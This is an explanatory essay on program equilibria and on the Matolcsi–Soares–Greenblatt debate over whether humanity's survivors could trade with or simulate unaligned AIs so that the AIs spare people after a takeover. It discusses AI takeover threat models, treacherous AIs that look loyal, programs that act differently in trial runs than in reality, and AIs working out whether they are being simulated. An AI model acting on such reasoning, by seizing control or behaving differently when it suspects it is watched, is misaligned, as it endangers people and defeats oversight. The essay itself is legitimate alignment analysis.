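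A limit on proof length also means that FairBot may defect against a program that would cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent, which it identifies by searching for a proof that its counterpart's code matches that opponent's. When it meets FairBot, this search fails and it cooperates. But FairBot must prove that the search fails before it can cooperate in return, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the same limit. If it doesn't, FairBot defects, even though it has the program's full code.

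### Running the other program

It may be impossible to prove anything about what an opaque program such as a large neural network will do, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program can instead run its counterpart to see what it does, but if both programs do this, they need a way to avoid running each other forever.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. Oesterheld compares it to TIT FOR TAT, with the chance of cooperating outright replacing the cooperative first move.

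Suppose ε is 5% and Ada and Ben both use the program. Ada's program usually runs Ben's, which usually runs Ada's, and so on. Each program in this chain has a 5% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. The chain contains 20 programs on average, and more than 100 in about 0.6% of cases. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so both players always cooperate.

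Unlike FairBot, Ada's program can be exploited, but only slightly. It cooperates with an unconditional defector 5% of the time, so on average she gets 0.95 gardens instead of 1 and the defector gets 1.15 statues.

Ben can't gain much by cooperating only some of the time, either. If his program cooperates with probability c, Ada's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and he expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c)

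statues. This increases with c whenever ε is less than two thirds, so he does best by always cooperating. The calculation assumes that his program behaves in the real game as it does when Ada's program runs it. If it could tell the difference, it could cooperate in the trial run and then defect. Matolcsi's scheme depends on the same assumption.

Programs that use different methods can also cooperate. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that his ε program and FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium. If FairBot could prove that the ε program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and the ε program would copy it. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem implies that FairBot can prove that the ε program cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

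### A noisy measure of similarity

All these programs have full access to each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each player only a single number measuring how different the two players' decision rules are.

One of their examples has the same payoffs as Ada and Ben's game. Each player submits a threshold, then observes the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each player and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A player cooperates if the total they observe is no greater than their own threshold. If both submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise is never above 1, so both always cooperate.

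Suppose Ben lowers his threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so he cooperates when 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. Ada's threshold is still 1, so she cooperates 90% of the time. Ben expects 3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9 statues, less than the three he had before. He gains 0.2 statues by defecting more often, but this also makes him look less like Ada, so she cooperates less and he loses 0.3.

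This doesn't require Ada to understand how Ben thinks, but their thresholds have to match. If Ada submits 1 and Ben submits 0.5, Ada cooperates half the time and Ben practically never does. She gets 0.5 gardens on average and he gets 2.5 statues. Matching thresholds of 0.5 are also an equilibrium, as are thresholds of zero or less, at which both players practically always defect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that in symmetric games like this one, under some conditions on the measure of difference, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. That makes it an obvious equilibrium for strangers to aim for, though it doesn't ensure that they will.

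They also proved that a measure of difference can sustain every outcome that full access can, even if it takes only the values 0 and 1, provided that it suits the outcome. In the proof, the measure is 0 only if both players submit the prescribed rules, which amounts to having a referee who already knows the deal. If the measure carries no information, the players face the ordinary game and defect.

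An experiment trained pairs of neural networks on a harder version of the dilemma to test whether machines could learn this kind of cooperation. Each move was a complicated function that the networks had to learn. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other.

| Training | Runs | Result | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses only | 26 | Generally mutual defection | −5.26 |
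| Pretraining, then best responses | 28 | Partial cooperation in 26 runs | −2.77 |

In pretraining, each network separately learned to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. This made the networks cooperate almost fully, but they cooperated less after training against each other. The signal alone did not produce cooperation, which appeared only after both networks had gone through the same pretraining, so they were not really unfamiliar to each other.

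### Undetectable changes

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial access more generally. In their model, each program receives a set of probabilities for which program the other one is. They proved that this information can be useless. Suppose Ben could replace any program he submits with one that looks the same to Ada's program but makes any move he likes. Then, however much else Ada's program can see, Ben makes the best response to Ada's move in any equilibrium where the players don't randomise over programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means he defects.

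This is the situation in Soares's story, where a treacherous AI can look exactly like a loyal one. Ada can know Ben's programming language, his history and most of his code, but that gives him no reason to cooperate unless her program would have seen something different if his had been going to defect. The result also shows why each program must be able to read the other. If Ada's program can read Ben's but his can't read hers, she can switch to defection unnoticed.

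Partial access can be enough when it reveals such changes. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs, each of which cooperated only if it was confident enough that the other program was one it would cooperate with. Each program received a signal about the other's identity, and access was measured as the share of uncertainty about that identity that the signal removed. When programs required 80% confidence and the signal reflected how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% access. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it when successful programs could spread. Programs that required 50% confidence needed only 14% access, while those that required certainty needed full access.

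These thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen and on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs must be. The players also knew the list of eight from the start. Nobody has such a list when meeting a real stranger, so the percentages are little help in estimating how much access would be enough.

A trader may need facts that are not in the other program's code. For example, Ada could read all of Ben's code without learning how much good soil he has. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the ε program to such cases by letting programs reveal private facts depending on what the other programs do.

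### Neural networks and separate worlds

These results show that two agents can cooperate without knowing each other in advance. But Barasz and colleagues say explicitly that their proofs don't show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the setup.

Such an exchange is much less useful for large neural networks, because proofs about them may be too hard to find. One network could take another's parameters as input, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out that if two networks do this to each other, at least one must process a network no smaller than itself, and most successful models are far larger than their inputs. The ε program avoids this problem by running the other network, provided that it has a working copy and enough computing power, and that the network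 can't distinguish a trial from the real interaction.

Language models can get around the difficulty by writing short programs that play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested models in such games and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies. A readable program is enough for a trade if it actually controls the move, but it reveals much less about what the model that wrote it would do if the model acted directly.

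A submitted program's code also stays fixed. The paperclip-maker in Soares's story could rewrite itself before it has to keep its side of the trade, so the human would need proofs about every later version.

The AI in Matolcsi's scheme can't read the descendants, so if they cared only about keeping their planets, they could refuse to pay and the AI would have seen the same evidence beforehand. The AI's knowledge of humanity solves this only if people who weren't going to pay would have left different evidence. A post promising ten planets is weak evidence because anyone can write one. Most other human writing is better evidence of what people value, because the people who wrote it didn't have this deal in mind, but it is less specific about whether their descendants would keep this promise.

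In a program game, even an author who follows CDT has a reason to submit FairBot, because the text she submits causes Ben's program to cooperate. If Ben is in another universe, there is no exchange, and nothing Ada writes can affect him. The similarity between their minds might still give her a reason to cooperate. The theorem about undetectable changes doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that Ben can change his program while Ada's stays the same, and people who argue from correlation reject that assumption. If Ada doesn't rely on similarity, she has to imagine the programs Ben might be running and examine those. She may be able to prove that one of them would cooperate with her, but the proof doesn't show how likely Ben is to be running it.

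## Whether there are too many possible counterparts to pay

A civilisation that wants to reward an unaligned AI in another world has to offer it something it values, and such AIs could value countless different things. In a comment under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares imagined that humans survive in 1% of worlds, an AI makes paperclips in another 1%, an AI makes giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out what had killed people in the other worlds, and they would have many kinds of AI to reward.

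Matolcsi's scheme avoids part of this problem, because descendants who have simulated an AI can examine it to find out what it wants. But they still have to choose which AIs to simulate. An agent that trades with AIs in other worlds without simulating them has to guess both which AIs exist and what they want.

### The bill for every goal

A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* estimated how many planets a payer would owe. If it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goal, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals. Covering them all would require one simulation for each, and the payer would owe ten planets for each AI that spared its humans. The commenter took 2¹⁰⁰ to be about 10³³, which made the total 10³⁴ planets. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ protons and the Earth about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so on these figures there is only enough matter for about 10³⁰ planets.

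2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the total required is a thousand times smaller than the commenter thought, but it is still about 13 times what the universe could supply. Even giving away everything would cover only about 8% of the goals. An AI would then expect about 0.8 planets in return for giving up one, so it would refuse the trade. The total also doubles with each extra bit needed to specify a goal, so at 120 bits it would be a million times larger.

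### Paying one AI chosen at random

Matolcsi replied that payers can use *sampling* instead of each covering every goal. Each payer chooses one goal at random, choosing each goal about as often as real AIs have it, and pays only an AI that has the chosen goal. Matolcsi imagines payers in many quantum branches, each spinning "a big quantum wheel", so that different branches choose different goals. If one AI in 2¹⁰⁰ wants gold obelisks, one payer in 2¹⁰⁰ offers planets for gold obelisks. Each payer gives up ten planets, however many goals there are.

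Dividing the ten planets among all the goals wouldn't work as well as choosing at random which goals receive them. With 2¹⁰⁰ goals, each share would weigh about a twentieth of a gram, less than a paperclip. Random choice gives each goal the same amount on average, but the chosen goals get enough to use.

Matolcsi explains this only briefly and worries that he might have it wrong. The following reconstruction shows when it works. Consider all the AIs with one particular goal, and let

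- h be the share of worlds that payers control, with AIs controlling the rest;
- p be the fraction of those AIs that have the goal;
- q be the chance that a payer chooses the goal;
- k be the payment, in planets;
- c be what sparing humanity costs an AI, also in planets.

The AIs with this goal control (1 − h)p of all worlds. If they spare their humans, they give up c planets in each of those worlds. Payers control h of all worlds and choose this goal in a fraction q of them, where they hand over k planets. An AI that values planets in proportion to their number, and cares about them in every world, gains from the deal when

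h × q × k > (1 − h) × p × c.

If the payers sample accurately, q equals p and the two cancel, leaving

h × k > (1 − h) × c.

The number of possible goals no longer matters. A rare goal makes payment less likely, but it also means fewer AIs with that goal are giving up planets.

Suppose payers control a tenth of all worlds (h = 0.1), an AI gives up one planet to spare humanity (c = 1), and the payment is ten planets (k = 10). The left side is 1 and the right side is 0.9, so the AI gains slightly. The payment has to exceed nine planets because there are nine worlds with an AI for each world with a payer.

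Soares's example works the same way. Humans and paperclip-makers each control 1% of worlds, but they can't trade one planet for one, because the humans also have to deal with the obelisk-makers and all the others. AIs control 99 worlds for each one that humans control, so the humans have to give up more than 99 planets for each planet spared. That number would be the same if all 99 AIs wanted paperclips, because it depends on how many worlds AIs control, not on how varied their goals are.

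### How wrong the payers can be

Payers won't know exactly how common each goal is. If they choose a goal half as often as they should, q is half of p. With h still at 0.1, the left side of the inequality falls to 0.5 while the right side stays at 0.9, so an AI that knew about the error would refuse ten planets. The payers could still make the deal worthwhile by offering more than 18. In general, the smallest sufficient payment rises in proportion to the error:

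| How often payers choose the goal, compared with how common it is | Payment needed for each planet spared |
|---|---|
| Equally often | More than 9 planets |
| Half as often | More than 18 planets |
| A thousandth as often | More than 9,000 planets |
| 1/2⁵⁰ as often | More than 10¹⁶ planets |
| 1/2⁸⁰ as often | More than 10²⁵ planets |

The payers would make the error in the fourth row if they spread their guesses evenly over 2⁵⁰ times as many goals as real AIs have. On Soares's figure, a payer has 10²⁴ star systems' worth of resources. Even if each planet in the table stood for a whole star system, 10¹⁶ of them would be only a hundred-millionth of that. The payment in the last row would take about ten universes. On these assumptions, a payer that gave away everything could make up for an error of at most about 2⁷⁶.

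The payers' model therefore doesn't have to be precise, but it can't be arbitrarily bad. Payers can make up for guesses that are wrong by a factor of a thousand or a million by offering more. But each additional bit of error doubles the amount they must offer, so they can soon run out of resources. They can tolerate less error if they control fewer worlds or if the AI must give up more to spare humanity.

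The kind of error matters too. Suppose 80% of AIs want paperclips and 20% want obelisks, but payers think the two goals are equally common. They then choose paperclips 0.625 times as often as they should and obelisks 2.5 times as often. If they offer ten planets, the obelisk-makers accept and the paperclip-makers refuse, so humans survive in a fifth of the worlds that AIs control. Both would accept fifteen planets. When payers confuse one real goal with another, some AIs are always overpaid, but when payers choose goals that no AI has, real AIs get nothing from those payments, which can make the deal worse for all of them at once.

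Another commenter thought such mistakes would cancel out. They imagined trying to bring back a dead person by generating a random file meant to describe them. One attempt would almost certainly produce somebody else, but if people in vast numbers of branches all tried to bring back different people, each of the dead would appear somewhere. Similarly, one payer's wrong model of an AI would be an accurate model of another AI in some other branch.

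This works if every goal that payers might imagine belongs to some AI, and if payers mistakenly imagine each goal in proportion to how many AIs have it. Soares thought that AIs would have only a tiny fraction of the goals that seem possible, in which case most wrong models would describe no AI that exists.

### If there is only one world

Sampling seems to need many worlds, because otherwise there aren't enough payers for every goal to be sampled. Matolcsi accepts that people who believe there is only one world may not want to think in terms of acausal trade at all. For them, he returns to his original scheme, in which an AI can't tell whether it has taken over the real Earth or a simulated one.

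In that version, h is the chance that humanity succeeds, rather than the share of worlds where it does. Suppose that chance is 10%, and that a successful humanity would run one simulation of an AI takeover, choosing the AI's goal with the same probabilities as in reality. An AI in control then has a 10% chance of being in the simulation and a 90% chance of being in the real world. If it spares the humans, it expects to gain one planet (10% of ten) and lose 0.9 of a planet (90% of one), as before. The number of possible goals cancels out again, because the AI's own goal is as likely to occur in the simulation as in reality.

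But with only one world, the AI is betting on whether that world is real, because if it is, humanity has lost and nobody will pay. With many worlds, the AI can be certain that its own world is real and still gain from the deal, because payers in other worlds make the things it wants.

A commenter argued that the deal could still work without simulations or other worlds if the AI is updateless. Matolcsi deferred to the commenter on this. Such an AI has to act for the sake of worlds it knows are not real, which only some decision theories recommend.

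### Civilisations that never existed

Soares had anticipated the sampling reply. Suppose one branch in a billion contains a much more competent version of Earth, and the rest contain civilisations that AIs have destroyed. The competent Earth could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion, then spend a millionth of its resources on rescuing that civilisation. Soares objected that the competent Earth has no list of the civilisations that actually died. It can choose only from those that seem plausible, and he expected that almost none of these would ever have existed.

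He compared real histories to thin, wiggly curves etched on a disk. It is easy to pick a point on the disk and draw a plausible curve through it, but much harder to pick a point on one of the etched curves.

He also gave the example of a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. Anyone who knows its temperature and pressure can write down a plausible arrangement of its particles. But if they ran the physics backwards from that arrangement, the particles would almost certainly not return to the corner. Guessing how the particles were arranged ten minutes ago and running the physics forward from there hardly helps, because the gas had already spread out by then. Similarly, a payer that invents a plausible Earth and simulates it until it builds an AI has probably invented an Earth that physics never produced.

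Soares expressed the gap in bits of *entropy*, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities a probability distribution is spread over. If the payers' distribution has N more bits than the real one, they choose any particular real civilisation about 1/2ᴺ as often as they should. His best guess was that more than 50 extra bits would remain even if the payers used as much as a star's resources to study the question, and he thought 1,000 was quite possible.

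Soares pointed out that an excess of 50 bits would already be too much if only one branch in a billion had a payer. The inequality gives the same result. If h is a billionth and the payer gives everything it has, which is 10²⁴ star systems, it can make up for an error of at most a factor of 10¹⁵, slightly less than 2⁵⁰. An excess of 1,000 bits would be more than any payer could make up for. But Soares didn't calculate either number, and he said he was very uncertain about them.

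### Whether the AI could tell

Matolcsi answered that the AI, like the payers, doesn't know which civilisations physics produces, so it can't tell whether its own is real or invented.

He gave an example with two AIs, one that wants paperclips and lives in the real world, and one that wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation run by aliens in another galaxy. Their code, histories and surroundings differ. God tells them that they are the only two AIs, and that the simulated one will get ten real planets if it gives up a simulated one, while the real one will get nothing for giving up a planet. If neither can tell which it is, each would have a 50% chance of gaining ten planets and a 50% chance of losing one by giving up a planet, so both should do it. The aliens don't need to model the paperclip-maker or even know that it exists.

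Soares thought the argument worked only because God announces to the AIs that the simulation is as likely as the real world. Without that announcement, an AI would have to work out the probabilities itself. If the simulators could have chosen any of 2ᴺ worlds, the chance that they chose this one would be tiny, so the AI should be almost certain that its world was real.

Matolcsi gave another example that needs no announcement. Suppose evolved life succeeds in building an aligned AI half the time, and each success leads to two simulations in which an unaligned AI takes over. A young AI that knows only this should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is in a simulation, because there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and the name of the person who built it. These facts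 are surprising, but if the AI can't tell what real worlds tend to be like, they are just as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one, so it should still think the chance is two thirds.

The p and q in the inequality should be the AI's own estimates. Suppose that payers control a tenth of all worlds, and that each simulates one AI with a goal that no real AI ever has. Real AIs then give up planets and never get anything back. But an AI that can't tell whether its goal is real or invented still has a 10% chance of being in a simulation. It expects to gain one planet and lose 0.9, the same as if the payers had sampled perfectly. An error in the payers' model makes the AI refuse only if the AI can detect it.

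A commenter objected that an ideal reasoner could detect the simulation. A *Solomonoff inductor* is an imaginary reasoner that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program that places the reasoner in a real world has to generate the quantum multiverse and pick out a branch. A program that places it in a simulation also has to find the simulation within the branch, which makes the program longer and therefore less probable.

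Matolcsi didn't see why the second program should be longer, since both programs have to specify a branch, a planet, a place and a time, whether the planet is Earth or one with a computer simulating Earth. Soares replied that this would be right if the simulators had only one simulation they could run, but that if they had 2ᴺ to choose from, the second program would need N more bits to specify which one they ran.

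### What Soares conceded

The two couldn't resolve their disagreement, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges they both trusted would side with him. Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms in private, so they never needed the judges. He then posted a correction in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, calling his claim that simulators can't concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

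One of his reasons was that simulations take place in a real branch with plenty of weight, so an AI inside one is as real as the computer running it, even if the simulators are very unsure which civilisations are real. Another was that, instead of inventing civilisations, simulators could watch the evolved species in their own part of the universe, wait until one was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample.

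Even if simulators invent civilisations, Soares now thought that unaligned AIs should accept the deal as long as the simulations are convincing. AIs as a group end up with more resources if they all accept, so an AI that can't tell whether it is real or simulated should expect to gain. He added the condition that AIs must not be able to predict any difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs. For example, if an AI that wanted paperclips could work out that simulated AIs wanted obelisks much more often than real ones did, it would have a reason to refuse.

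Soares didn't concede that humanity is likely to get a good outcome. He thought the scheme amounted to unaligned AIs selling the people they had conquered to nearby aliens, who might want them for strange purposes. But he accepted that the share of aliens acting on an agreement, rather than a whim, was not vanishingly small.

The commenter who raised the ideal reasoner wasn't convinced by the concession. If simulators choose from a huge range of possible worlds, they never simulate most of them. If an ideal reasoner observed its surroundings in full detail and calculated that they occur in one real branch, but that no simulator in any branch ever ran that exact world, it would immediately and correctly conclude that it was not in a simulation.

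The commenter acknowledged that this requires a reasoner that can tell a perfect simulation from a very good one, which no limited mind can do. Soares agreed that even another superintelligence would in practice find it hard to fool a superintelligence. The simulators might have to interfere with its attempts to check, which would strain the trade and come close to a threat. But he thought the point hardly mattered, because simulators could still use real aliens.

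A Solomonoff inductor can't be built, since no computer could finish its calculations. Matolcsi's AI also has to commit while it is young, long before it could calculate which histories physics tends to produce, so his answer seems right for that AI. The commenter's point matters more when two mature superintelligences try to trade without simulations, because the AI may then know a good deal about how common its goal is and how often payers choose it. The deal would depend on how accurate the payers' model was, and nobody has estimated that in any detail.

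### Checking what the chosen AI did

Once payers have chosen an AI, they still have to find out whether it spared its humans. If they reward every paperclip-maker they choose regardless of what it did, no paperclip-maker has a reason to spare anyone. Soares's human makes the same mistake by releasing an AI on a guess.

The inequality can be extended to include this. Let t be the chance that payers reward an AI that spared people, and f the chance that they mistakenly reward one that didn't. Sparing people then benefits the AI when

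h × q × k × (t − f) > (1 − h) × p × c.

If sampling is accurate, payers exist in a tenth of worlds, and the payment is ten planets, t − f has to exceed 0.9, which requires a nearly perfect check. If the payment is 100 planets, t − f only has to exceed 0.09. The effects of sampling errors and checking errors multiply. If payers choose a goal half as often as they should, and their check gives t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the payment has to exceed 36 planets, compared with nine without either error.

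Payers who run a simulation can watch what the AI does. Those who trade without one have to predict it, and Matolcsi asked how they would find out what the AIs in other worlds want or which of them leave humans alive. He thought there was about a 50% chance that they would need some kind of simulation, in which case the trade would amount to his original scheme. A commenter thought that predictions would work if they were accurate enough, and saw a moral advantage in them because payers wouldn't have to create AIs that might be conscious.

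Payers who sample therefore still have to do the inspection that Soares asks for. They can use a rough distribution to choose an AI, but they then have to learn a great deal about it. This is still a much smaller task than identifying in advance the one AI that took over a particular Earth. The payers can study any AI that is typical enough, using the resources of a civilisation that has already succeeded.

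The AI also has to predict the payers, and one commenter pointed out that it may have to do so before it is good at it. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it is still at an early stage of development. If it can't yet predict what distant payers will do, its behaviour can't depend on their choices, and the payers, knowing this, would have no reason to pay. The commenter thought that a clearly specified, binding commitment by humanity might help, but that other civilisations or branches would have to make similar commitments to save the people in this one.

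Payers who can sample well might not need the AI's cooperation. Another commenter suggested that these payers could simulate many possible worlds, using quantum coins to vary the details. They could then find people who were about to die and bring them out to live in the payers' world. Soares doubted that it would be much harder to work out which civilisation to rescue than to work out what to pay the AI that destroyed it. Rescuing people this way would also remove the need to check whether an AI had kept its side of a deal. But the people on the original Earth would still die, and Matolcsi wants to save them, not only copies of them.

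## Whether the other side exists and can afford the price

Sampling goals well and checking AIs accurately won't help if the other side doesn't exist or owns too little. The agents in Armstrong's *Acausal trade* can't be sure the others exist. This doubt causes the "double decrease" mentioned earlier, in which each side gives less and expects less in return.

### The double decrease

In Armstrong's example, two agents can help each other, and each extra bit of help reduces the giver's utility more than the last. Once an agent has given x units, giving more reduces its utility at a rate of x per unit. If each is certain that the other exists, both keep giving until the utility lost by giving a little more equals the utility gained in return, which happens at one unit. Giving that unit lowers each agent's utility by 0.5 in total and receiving one raises it by 1, so each has a net gain of 0.5.

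Suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. A unit of help in return is then worth only q on average, so each agent stops after giving q units and loses q²/2 by doing so. The other agent, if it exists, also gives q units, so the average return is q² and the net gain is q²/2.

| Chance that the other exists | Help each gives | Cost of giving it | Average help received | Net gain |
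|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the chance that a partner exists cuts the gain to a quarter. Many possible partners can make up for this. An agent that deals separately with n partners, each with probability q of existing, gains nq²/2, so a hundred partners that each have a 10% chance of existing are worth as much as one that certainly exists.

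Armstrong concluded that most of the obstacles to acausal trade were practical, though he had expected to find subtle theoretical ones. Some agents may be so unusual that nobody can guess they exist. Others may have incompatible values or ideas of fairness, or designers who built them not to trade. He thought there might be so many possible agents that a lot of trade would happen anyway. But he warned that a trader can only imagine its counterparts, so its biases can easily distort its estimates.

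The bargain over Earth works differently, because the AI's choice is nearly all or nothing and its counterparts badly want it to spare Earth. They can respond to doubt by offering more. By the sampling inequality, counterparts who control a share h of worlds must offer more than (1 − h)/h planets for each planet spared. If h falls from 10% to 0.1%, this threshold rises from 9 planets to 999. The deal fails only when the required offer is more than they can or will give.

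### Confidence and branches

Soares points out, in a comment that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, that being 20% confident that humanity will succeed is different from believing that it succeeds in 20% of quantum branches. For example, a spectator might know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The spectator would be 50% confident of heads, but if the coin has two tails, it lands tails in practically every branch.

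Alignment may be similar. Civilisation may be able to solve the problem despite making many mistakes, or the problem may be far beyond it. Nobody yet knows which, but in either case nearly all branches might have the same outcome. If humanity fails, the problem was probably too hard, in which case few branches will contain survivors who can provide their side of the trade.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that almost every branch succeeds and an 80% chance that only one in a billion does. Overall confidence in success is about 20%, which suggests giving up four planets for each planet spared. But if only one in a billion branches succeeds, the trade requires giving up a billion planets for each one spared.

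One commenter replied that an AI would have to gather evidence to learn how hard the problem was for humans, and that Matolcsi's deadline makes it commit before it has that evidence. Another pointed out that mature superintelligences trading with each other could take as long as they liked to work it out.

Matolcsi also suggests that humanity's descendants should simulate some civilisations even less prepared than ours. An AI that had taken over such a world might suspect that more competent versions of humanity were running the simulation. The descendants could also simulate worlds with much smaller universes, so that an AI would suspect its simulators had far more resources than anyone in its own world. Both ideas depend on the AI still being unsure how common its potential trading partners are and how many resources they have.

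### The price of one star

Soares asked how rare survivors could be before they could no longer pay. Suppose success required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to go the right way. Survivors would then control about 2⁻⁷⁵ of all branches, or one in 4 × 10²². Soares took that to be roughly the number of stars a civilisation can reach, so by giving away everything, the survivors could pay for about one star in each lost branch. (With the 10²⁴ star systems used earlier, the limit is closer to 2⁻⁸⁰.)

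Matolcsi at first took 2⁻⁷⁵ as an estimate of humanity's chances. Soares explained that it was only the "can you buy a star" threshold. His view of the actual share depended on when the branches split:

- For people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching, he thought the share of branches in which those same people survive was far below the threshold.
- For a split 50 years ago, he thought 75 well-placed accidents could very likely save civilisation, because they could change who was born.
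- For a split in 2024, his best guess was that a doomed world would need more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought small accidents make much more difference over a few years. For instance, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development, or an illness could keep a researcher from working.

Greenblatt used Soares himself as an example. Suppose Soares is 35, and the chance of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if he had never existed. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether somebody like him was born. That event would change humanity's chances by nearly four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. Over ten years, about ten such events might spare him an illness and give him another week of work, which by the same reasoning would lower the chance of a takeover by about one in ten trillion. Matolcsi added that if Soares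 thought accidents mattered less than this, he would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

Greenblatt acknowledged that this argument has a weakness, because the one in ten billion is an average over everything that might be true about alignment, including that it is easy enough for one researcher to matter. If the problem is far too hard, Soares might make no such difference. Soares gave a related answer, that his work is worthwhile because of the worlds where his choices affect survival. He can believe that such worlds are reasonably likely and still think that a world that fails was never close to succeeding.

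The example is therefore more convincing for splits that happened decades ago, where Soares largely agrees, than for splits in the last few years. Even Greenblatt's figure leaves the surviving branches with little to spare. He accepted that one surviving branch in ten billion would be "rough from a trade perspective".

### Which survivors would care

Branches that split off earlier include more survivors, but Soares thinks those survivors would have less reason to save this particular population. People in a branch that split off very recently would see the dead as other versions of themselves, but nearly all of them die too. If a branch that split off generations ago survived, its people would have a great many lost populations to choose from. Soares suspects that people count only very close versions of themselves as themselves. He once saw a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat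 and mourn that a different person would get to eat it.

Greenblatt expects people to care about branches that split off much earlier. Many people are over 50, so they exist on both sides of a split that happened 35 years ago and may care about the other versions of themselves and their children. He guessed that the split would reduce their concern by less than a factor of ten. Matolcsi added that the number of lost populations matters only in relation to the number of survivors. If a hundred times as many branches need help and a hundred times as many can give it, each survivor gives up the same amount.

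The resources could also come from any evolved species, as in the insurance pool. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life ends up with about half of all resources. He thought that even with only a thousandth, it could prevent the worst of the killing using fairly few resources.

### One planet or a year's delay

Sparing humanity might require the AI to give up more than a planet. Its fastest way into space could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make the planet uninhabitable. Leaving people alive would then delay the AI's expansion.

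Delay matters because the expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of everything reachable. The loss is greater if aliens are expanding towards the AI and will claim some of the same space. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already have conquered Earth. He concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million.

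The sampling inequality gives the share of their resources that survivors would have to pay, if they sample accurately and the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity:

| Share of worlds with survivors | For one star system | For a year's delay, no competing aliens | For a year's delay, competing aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 10²³ | 1 part in 550 million | 1 part in 11 million |
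| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 10²¹ | 1 part in 5 million | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 5,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 part in 10¹⁵ | 20% | Ten times everything they own |

The delay is a much bigger obstacle than the loss of the planet. If one branch in a billion survives, the survivors can easily compensate the AI for a star system in every lost branch, but compensating it for a year's delay would take a fifth of what they own or more than they have. If survivors are common, even the delay would take only a small share. Matolcsi calculated that if a successful humanity divided the universe equally among everyone now alive, the shares of 80 people could cover a loss of one part in 100 million. More people would have to contribute if fewer than half of worlds succeed, or to give the AI more than it loses.

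The delay might be shorter than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI by less than a month. The AI could build at full speed until it could make shelters, then move everyone into them and continue building, even if its industry later boiled the oceans. He thinks preserving Earth would probably delay it by less than a year. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources.

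A commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that keeping people alive would set the AI back much more than Matolcsi assumed, because it would lose its ideal starting base. Matolcsi replied that he would be surprised if it delayed the AI by more than a year. The commenter answered that even a year would give another hostile AI time to appear. In the post, Matolcsi had suggested that the AI might build its industry on Mars instead. He also thought a sensible AI would spend a long time thinking before it launched probes that it might lose control of. But those compensating the AI would need far more resources if it heavily discounted the future, or if several AIs were racing each other into space.

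A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about people might still prefer the galaxy. This is a problem for anyone relying on the AI's kindness, but less of one for a trade, because the other side can offer the AI more galaxies than it would lose.

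### Violence during the takeover

Restraint during the takeover itself would require the AI to give up much more. If killing most people would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, holding back would mean giving up 1% of everything it hopes to own, a million times Matolcsi's limit for a year's delay. If a tenth of worlds had counterparts that would compensate the AI, those counterparts would have to give up 9% of their resources for this alone. Greenblatt thought that one part in ten million might be enough to protect people once the AI had nearly complete control, but changing its plans for taking over would require much more.

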